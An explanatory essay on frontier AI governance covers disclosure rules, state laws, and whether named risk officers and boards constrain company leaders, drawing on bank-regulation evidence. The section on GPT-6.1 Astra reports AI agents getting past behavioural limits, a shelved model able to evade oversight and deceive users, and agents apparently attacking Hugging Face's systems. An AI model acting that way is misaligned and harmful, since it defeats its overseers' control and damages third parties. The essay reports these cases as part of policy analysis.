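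Microsoft's answers, on the OECD's site, contain the best example of people outside a product team setting conditions for that team. Employees referred 396 cases to the Sensitive Uses team in 2024, 77% of them about generative AI. One case involved a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports. As the reviewers required, the product team kept the tool switched off by default and had a radiologist approve each draft. Employees must refer systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria are better suited to reviewing products than to assessing the systemic risks of a new model, although help with a weapon could presumably count as a risk of injury.

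A report's length is a poor guide to the quality of a company's governance. Anthropic wrote the shortest of the four reports and had the highest governance score in SaferAI's assessment.

### Comparability and usefulness

The OECD's early findings were favourable. Most participants had added AI risk to their existing risk management or set up separate AI governance, and some described board oversight. Participants also told the OECD that filling in the report helped them clarify roles and responsibilities. This may be the most useful part of the exercise, since writing down who handles an incident may reveal that nobody does. However, the participants were assessing a process they had volunteered for.

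Outside assessments found the reports hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes the wide differences between them partly to the questionnaire's loose structure. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, interviewed practitioners and designers of the framework, and received 110 survey responses. Thirteen organisations reported on company-wide practices, another ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. A reader comparing two developers' release decisions might therefore find that only one had written about a release.

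Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish their existing practices from those they were planning or trying out. The OECD had often asked whether an organisation did something, and companies answered that they did without explaining how. The researchers found this especially noticeable in answers about accountability, which revealed little about how companies assign responsibility and make sure that people meet it. They suggest that large companies under close public scrutiny may give less detail than they could, and may manage what outsiders see by pointing them to the companies' own documents.

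About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. A report puts little pressure on anyone if few people read it. However, business customers could use the answers to choose a supplier if those were easier to compare.

Bogen and colleagues recommend more specific prompts that would have companies state, among other things, whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who has authority in a high-risk situation, how warnings reach that person, which roles are responsible at each stage of development, and what the board oversees. They also want companies to disclose whether an independent party has audited their answers. Had the prompts been this specific in 2025, OpenAI would have had an obvious place to mention its committee's power to delay a release, and Google would have had to explain what "inform" meant.

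### What Version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form is more structured and separates model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its work. It also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

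The separation of roles in the supply chain is the most useful change for governance, because a frontier developer's answers will no longer appear alongside those of a consultancy answering the same questions from a different position in the chain. The OECD's list of main changes includes no new questions on boards, risk owners or the authority to stop a release. More structure should make answers easier to compare, but a company can tick a box for "board oversight" without explaining what its board can do.

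Reporting companies have some influence over the form. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the OECD-led task force that developed Version 2.0. Companies know which questions are practical to answer but have little reason to propose ones that would embarrass them.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral AI, and the OECD emphasised small and medium-sized firms. Mistral's pledge is valuable because METR's index listed no published safety framework for it, so a report might be its fullest public account of who manages risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the launch list, though organisations can join at any time. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for reports in its next review.

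### What California requires companies to publish

California's Senate Bill 53 has required some of this disclosure since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework. The hypothetical 40-person company described earlier would not have to publish one, however dangerous its model was.

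A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. One is the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest, and another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Together these should give some account of who makes that decision. But the law only requires the company to describe its approach. It does not list roles or require different people to hold them. If the head of research owned, monitored and accepted a risk, a framework that described this accurately would satisfy the duty to publish, and readers could then see the conflict of interest.

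A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A developer could therefore replace a named risk officer with "appropriate leaders", but it would have to publish and justify that change if it was material.

The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish its framework, misleads the public about whether it follows the framework, fails to report an incident, or violates the framework. If a developer's framework requires its risk officer to approve every release, the developer breaks the law by releasing a model without that approval, even if the model proves harmless.

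A $1 million penalty is small for the companies involved. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act. Several violations could add up to more, but it is unclear whether releasing one model without three required approvals would count as one violation or three. Members of the public cannot sue when a company breaks its framework, so enforcement depends on one office's priorities and its ability to find out what happened inside the company. Employees may be the best source of that information, so the law's protection for some whistleblowers matters here too.

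Voluntary reports can also create legal risk. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition would probably cover a new Hiroshima report, so a developer that described a nonexistent board committee in one could face legal consequences in California that the OECD cannot impose.

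### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As in California, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. A developer that operates in both states will probably write one framework for both, so the New York law may affect roles mainly by giving a second attorney general a reason to read that framework.

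The Illinois duty to publish a framework starts in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From January 2027, large developers must file yearly statements about their ownership and avoid material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk. The ownership information is useful because a description of a board committee means little to someone who does not know who chooses the directors.

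The federal government could still override these laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against separate state rules on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its own law seven months after the order. A federal statute could replace all three laws, and might require either more or less disclosure about roles.

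Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effect. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still treated California's implementation of the law as a set of open choices that would affect AI policy in other states and countries. One such choice is how strictly to read a company's description of its own governance. If the attorney general accepted any paragraph that mentioned governance, the duty would add little to what companies already published.

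### Whether liability rewards vague promises

Stelling and colleagues scored how well companies describe their governance to the public. Microsoft received 90%, and four of the twelve companies received 10%. Microsoft's overall governance score was 25%, so a company can be open about arrangements that the researchers consider incomplete. Stelling and colleagues also found that vague commitments in the frameworks make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it did what it committed to.

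A law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises could make this worse. Suppose one developer writes, "The chief risk officer approves every release in writing," and another writes, "Senior leaders review significant releases as appropriate." Both launch a model while their risk officer is on leave. The first company has broken its framework and could be penalised, while the second can claim that it followed its own, although it had told the public much less. A lawyer would sensibly advise the first company to adopt similarly vague wording.

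Companies were already writing vague frameworks before they faced this liability. xAI weakened its promise of outside testing in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. The company may have anticipated the law, but wanting more freedom in future decisions would explain the change just as well. Liability is therefore hard to blame for the vagueness of current frameworks, though it could make later versions vaguer.

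A possible fine of $1 million gives a company with billions in revenue little reason to rewrite its governance policy, but also little reason to delay a profitable launch that would break the policy. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits might cost much more, and those risks also grow when a company makes specific promises.

The EU Code gives companies a reason to be specific about who is responsible, because a signatory with a vague description would have trouble showing that it qualified for the presumption of compliance. California's law offers no comparable benefit, so a precise description mainly gives the attorney general more to enforce.

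Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to state a few facts: which post approves a release, which posts can stop it, who monitors the risk owner, and what the board receives before the release. Vague wording such as "senior leaders" would then breach the duty to publish instead of protecting the company. These facts would fit on one page and reveal little that a rival or an attacker could use. Companies could still choose weak arrangements, and a small group of founders might hold all these posts, but the public would know that before the launch.

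## Whether written roles constrain company leaders

A company can publish exactly who approves a release, who monitors the risk and what the board receives, and its chief executive may still get his way every time. A role constrains leaders only if it sometimes changes what they do when they would prefer to do something else. Four questions help to show whether it could:

- Can the person in the role stop a decision, or only advise on it?
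- Can the leaders whom that person might stop remove them?
- Can the same leaders rewrite the document that creates the role?
- Would anyone outside the company learn that the leaders had ignored it?

A veto does little to constrain a chief executive who can immediately dismiss the person who holds it or, if that person is protected from dismissal, delete the post from the policy. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Those conditions depend on somebody having the authority to order the halt and keeping the job long enough to do so.

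The table applies the four questions to five cases from 2023 to 2026.

| Case | Could the role stop a decision? | Could leaders remove the holder? | Could leaders rewrite the document? | Would outsiders learn of a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes, but staff and investors reversed the result | Not legally; most of the directors left anyway | Not without the board | Yes, at once |
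| Google DeepMind's councils, 2025 | They could refuse a response plan | Not stated | Yes | Unlikely once the names had gone |
| xAI's risk owners, 2025 | No such power stated | Not stated | Yes | There is little left to breach |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, 2026 | Perhaps, jointly with the chief executive | Probably | With the board's approval | Yes, for changes to the policy |
| OpenAI's safety committee, 2026 | Yes, on paper | Only through the foundation's board | Yes, for the framework | Mainly if the company or its staff disclosed it |

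### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Few overseers in the industry had such strong formal powers. The directors ran a non-profit that controlled the business, so they did not answer to shareholders, and four of the six votes were enough to remove him.

Altman returned five days after the board removed him. By then, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, had offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after a review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that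 his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Altman had no legal power to dismiss those directors, but he didn't need it because the staff and the main investor sided with him, and the company could not operate without them. Legal protection from removal is therefore less useful to an overseer when most of the company's value lies in people who can resign together.

Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about safety decisions. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the directors dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. If they had instead delayed one model by a month, employees would have lost far less and most would probably have stayed. Dismissing the chief executive is too drastic a response to a borderline test result, so a board that can do only that will usually do nothing. A board could more easily use a narrower power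 to delay a single release.

The directors also gave almost no reasons, and their accusation about candour was easy to dismiss as a personal quarrel. Employees might have reacted differently to a documented breach of a written duty, such as a launch that skipped a required review, though nobody can know.

### Google DeepMind's three councils

Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework required a response plan when tests showed a model approaching a dangerous level of capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the framework, governance bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

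This was a smaller commitment than the three names suggest, because "such as" and "and/or" meant that any one of the councils, or some other body, would be enough. It was also unclear whether the councils controlled releases. An unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body" judged the safety case, the company's argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In the post introducing this version, Google DeepMind (2025) called the new process for dangerous models more rigorous, but it did not make clear who would apply it. The only duty clearly assigned to a particular body was the AGI Safety Council's periodic review.

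Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September, removed all three names and that duty. It also dropped the promise that a governance body would approve the response plan, and a sentence saying the plan might pause deployment or further development. It replaced these with criteria that a model must meet before the company accepts its risk.

Version 3.0 was stricter in one respect, and this gave more decisions to a body that Google DeepMind did not identify. The earlier version required a review of the safety case only before general release. Under Version 3.0, the "appropriate governance function" had to find the safety case adequate before any external deployment and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use.

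Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) adds a three-sentence section on governance. The section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it does not name any council, committee or executive. Its wording closely resembles Measure 8.1 of the EU Code. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the section "thin" and notes that this was the only version the company released without a press release. Version 3.1 lists its own changes, but its entry for Version 3.0 gives only a date, so the removal of the councils remains unexplained.

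The unnamed body also gained the power to accept the remaining risk of low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment of the model's capabilities. That is reasonable for a small trial, but outsiders don't know who is on the body, so they can't tell whether the people who waived the assessment also wanted the trial.

The councils may still meet. Google's responsibility report (2026) mentions "Governance Forums" and launch reviews, so the company may have changed the document without changing its practice. But the revision did change what would count as a breach. If a journalist had learned in the spring of 2025 that none of the three councils had seen a response plan, Google DeepMind would have had to say which other body had approved it. After September, the framework no longer promised that anyone would approve response plans.

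### "Would" and "may" at xAI

Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had gone from describing what it "would" do about severe risks to what it "may" do. For example, xAI replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency with "we may notify".

"Would" was already weaker than "will", but a company that says it would call the police can still be caught not calling them. A company that says it "may" call them keeps its word either way, so no outsider could discover a breach of the August wording.

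The change also affects people inside the company. Suppose one of xAI's risk owners wants to report a user who seems to be planning an attack, and the chief executive refuses. Under the February text, the risk owner could reply that the company had publicly promised to report such users. That is often a subordinate's best argument, because it rests on company policy rather than personal opinion. The August text allows the chief executive to refuse.

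There are innocent explanations. Emergencies differ, and calling the police immediately could sometimes be the wrong response. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. Unless the company publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it has done this or weakened its commitments.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

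Anthropic was far more open about a much larger change. It dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Stelling and colleagues record that the 2025 version of Anthropic's pledge already had an exception. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that it would then be adding little to the total risk. Leaders could therefore have avoided a pause before 2026, but they would have had to acknowledge the total risk publicly and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

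One argument for looser rules is that rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. If a score above the threshold automatically stops the company, everyone who designs, runs or interprets the test is under pressure to find a score below it. A company with more discretion may get more honest results. The argument has some merit, since nobody has a reason to dispute a threshold that has no consequences. But it applies to every rule with consequences, and the usual remedy is to have people who don't gain from the release do the assessment. A company whose thresholds distort its tests has reason to strengthen the position of those assessors, as well as reason to relax the thresholds.

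The chief executive could not properly make this change alone, because it needed the board's approval. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could object but had no veto. Under the current version, the Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the policy and proposes changes to it, so an officer who finds a promise hard to enforce can recommend dropping it.

Publishing the reasons did not prevent the change, but it let critics dispute them and gave employees and customers a chance to respond. Google DeepMind and xAI did not give theirs that chance. Even so, if leaders can withdraw a promise when it becomes hard to keep, it binds them only until then.

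Frequent revision of a safety framework is healthy if the framework is meant to help the company learn, but damaging if it is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues distinguish these two purposes and consider current frameworks better suited to learning. A company could serve both to some extent by applying any weaker rule only to models whose training has not yet begun. Leaders could then still correct a badly chosen threshold, but could not loosen it for a model that was about to cross it.

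### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. Its August pauses ended on the 28th, when it restarted its largest planned run. In late September, it paused training of its latest models after its agents again got past limits on their behaviour. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

*OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. OpenAI shelved the launch shortly before its developer conference, where it has usually presented new products,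 so the decision probably had a commercial cost.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but Reuters does not report that she made it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could have made it without the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee also had the power to halt a release. If the committee stopped the release against Altman's wishes, this would be the best evidence so far that a written role can restrain the head of a frontier developer. If Altman read the test results and agreed with them, the case shows that he was cautious about this model.

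The second explanation is that launching a model known to exceed its authorisation would have been a poor business decision in those weeks, whether or not written roles constrained the company's leaders. Altman had joined other executives that month in calling for slower development, and the company was under scrutiny for systems that had breached safeguards, including one that accessed Australia's health system database. Leaders who stop work can usually restart it too. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it did not let anyone outside the company make that judgement.

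Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the "seemingly unilateral decision" but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This objection would apply even if OpenAI's internal roles worked perfectly.

Roles may still have mattered before the final decision. Somebody had to design tests for deception, run them on a model that the product teams were expecting, and report that the model had failed. A chief executive who never sees bad results has no reason to be cautious. Formal roles like Jain's make it more likely that someone will run such tests and report the results to the chief executive, even if the people in those roles have no veto.

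The agent incidents of that summer exposed a different weakness in written roles. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. No executive had approved the attack, so a risk officer had no decision to oppose. It also happened during testing, before anyone proposed a release, so a veto over launches could not have prevented it. Many written roles apply mainly at release. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, requires the company to show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough before external deployment, but not before internal deployment.

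### Risk officers and bank risk

Banks offer more evidence because they have had risk officers for decades and publish their losses. The best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), uses an index to measure how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scores higher if it has a chief risk officer, if that officer is a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay is close to the chief executive's. The index also reflects how experienced the board's risk committee is and how often it meets.

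Banks with a higher index before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. Tail risk is useful for the comparison with AI because the role is meant to prevent rare disasters, and a bank's average return is a poor measure of that risk.

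Ellul and Yerramilli measured a risk officer's power by pay as well as job title. They treated a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive as more powerful than one who earns a tenth as much, since pay shows how highly the company values the person. Neither the EU Code nor the frontier frameworks cover the risk officer's pay in this way.

But a bank's caution may explain both why it pays its risk officer well and why it lends carefully. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences between banks that never change. Changes in a bank's attitude to risk could still affect the results. For example, a new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and cut lending in the same year.

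In a sample of American banks, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Boards that wanted to hear from the risk officer were probably more careful in other ways, so the reporting line may not have caused the difference. The result is still relevant to frontier developers, where the risk executive usually reports to the chief executive.

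A later study came closer to an experiment. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some already had both. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared changes in risk at banks that had to add a committee or officer with changes at other banks. They also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds. They found no sign that either a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk.

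That result matters more for frontier AI than the earlier ones because the EU Code also aims to create roles at companies that might not otherwise have them. But the 2010s were calm years for American banks, and a risk officer's value may show only in a crisis. Regulators were also making all large banks hold more capital, which could have hidden a small effect. Together, the studies suggest that banks with strong risk officers tend to be safer, but that a legal duty to appoint one does not by itself make a bank safer.

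HBOS, a British bank that nearly collapsed in 2008, shows that a company can give someone responsibility for risk without that role constraining its leaders. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, warned that the bank was growing too fast, and lost his job in 2004. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him for raising the problem. HBOS denied this, and a review it commissioned from the accountants KPMG rejected his claims. Whatever the reason he lost his job, the growth continued under his successor, who came from the sales side.

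### Personal accountability in British banks

It was also hard to hold anyone responsible after HBOS collapsed. By 2013 the regulator had fined only one senior HBOS executive, the head of corporate lending. That year the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must give the regulator a map showing how the statements fit together, so that gaps between managers' responsibilities are visible before anything goes wrong. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager personally for failing to take the steps that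 someone in that position could reasonably have taken. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but the government dropped this requirement before regulators used it. The regulator must therefore prove that the manager failed to take them.

Few managers have paid penalties. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his post for another three years. In 2023 Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, paid £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready for a transfer of the bank's computer systems. The transfer locked many customers out of their accounts. The regime helped in his case because TSB's written map of duties made him responsible for the supplier, so regulators did not have to work out years later whose job it had been.

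A small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators rarely act. In a 2020 review, most firms told the Bank of England's regulatory arm that the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have an incentive to speak well of their supervisor's rules. Nobody has isolated the regime's effect on bank risk, because it applied to every large British bank at once and there was no comparable group without it. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, mainly to reduce paperwork.

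Frontier guidance has copied banking's written record of who is responsible for what, but not the powers used to enforce it. Signatories of the EU Code tell the AI Office how they allocate responsibility, much as banks tell their supervisor. But the AI Office cannot reject a proposed risk officer, and fines under the AI Act and California's law are imposed on the company. An executive at a frontier developer who ignores a written duty risks their reputation and perhaps their job, while a British bank executive also risks a personal fine and a ban from the industry.

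### Final authority and the cost of overriding

Sceptics can point out that the same few people make the final decisions in almost all of these arrangements. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the vote on general matters. OpenAI's leaders could decide without their advisory group. Google DeepMind and xAI rewrote their documents without giving clear reasons. On this view, a written role lasts only as long as it suits the people who granted it. They can also argue that such a role may do some harm, because regulators and customers become less vigilant when they see a risk officer on an organisation chart.

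The evidence supports the sceptics, who doubt that written roles can constrain a determined leader. None of the five cases clearly shows a person in a written role making a lasting decision to stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's board came closest, but its decision did not last.

Defenders of named duties argue that these duties produce a record that makes a risk officer harder to override, though they don't expect the officer to defeat a determined founder. A chief executive who rejects a written objection knows that a court, a regulator or a journalist may one day read it. He may still go ahead, but he will want better reasons, and looking for them may change his mind. Named duties also give a regulator someone to question, which was decisive in the TSB case. When a regulator can only write to the company, the company can reply without any individual taking responsibility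 for the answer.

How much a written role matters depends on how often leaders are undecided. Most release decisions are probably less adversarial than public disputes suggest, and more like GPT-6.1 Astra, with an ambiguous result, a launch date and leaders who could be persuaded either way. A person whose job is to argue for caution can affect many of those decisions without ever winning an open argument, and outsiders would not see this influence. That makes the defenders' claim hard to test, because the public record would look the same whether the role prevented conflict or did nothing.

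The claim that a memo makes it riskier for a chief executive to overrule its author is easier to check, and at present it is only partly true. The risk rises only if someone outside the company might read the memo. British bank supervisors can demand such records and interview the people named in them. The AI Office can demand documents, but it relies largely on the company to learn which ones to ask for. Where nobody outside is likely to look, the chief executive can ignore a memo as easily as a spoken remark.

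Naming a risk officer can also shield the chief executive from blame. If the officer signs off on a release under pressure and the model causes harm, the officer takes the blame, even though the chief executive set the launch date and could have dismissed anyone who refused. The British regime deals with this by giving the chief executive a statement of responsibilities too. Most frontier frameworks leave the final decision to senior leaders, so their duty most needs to be written down.
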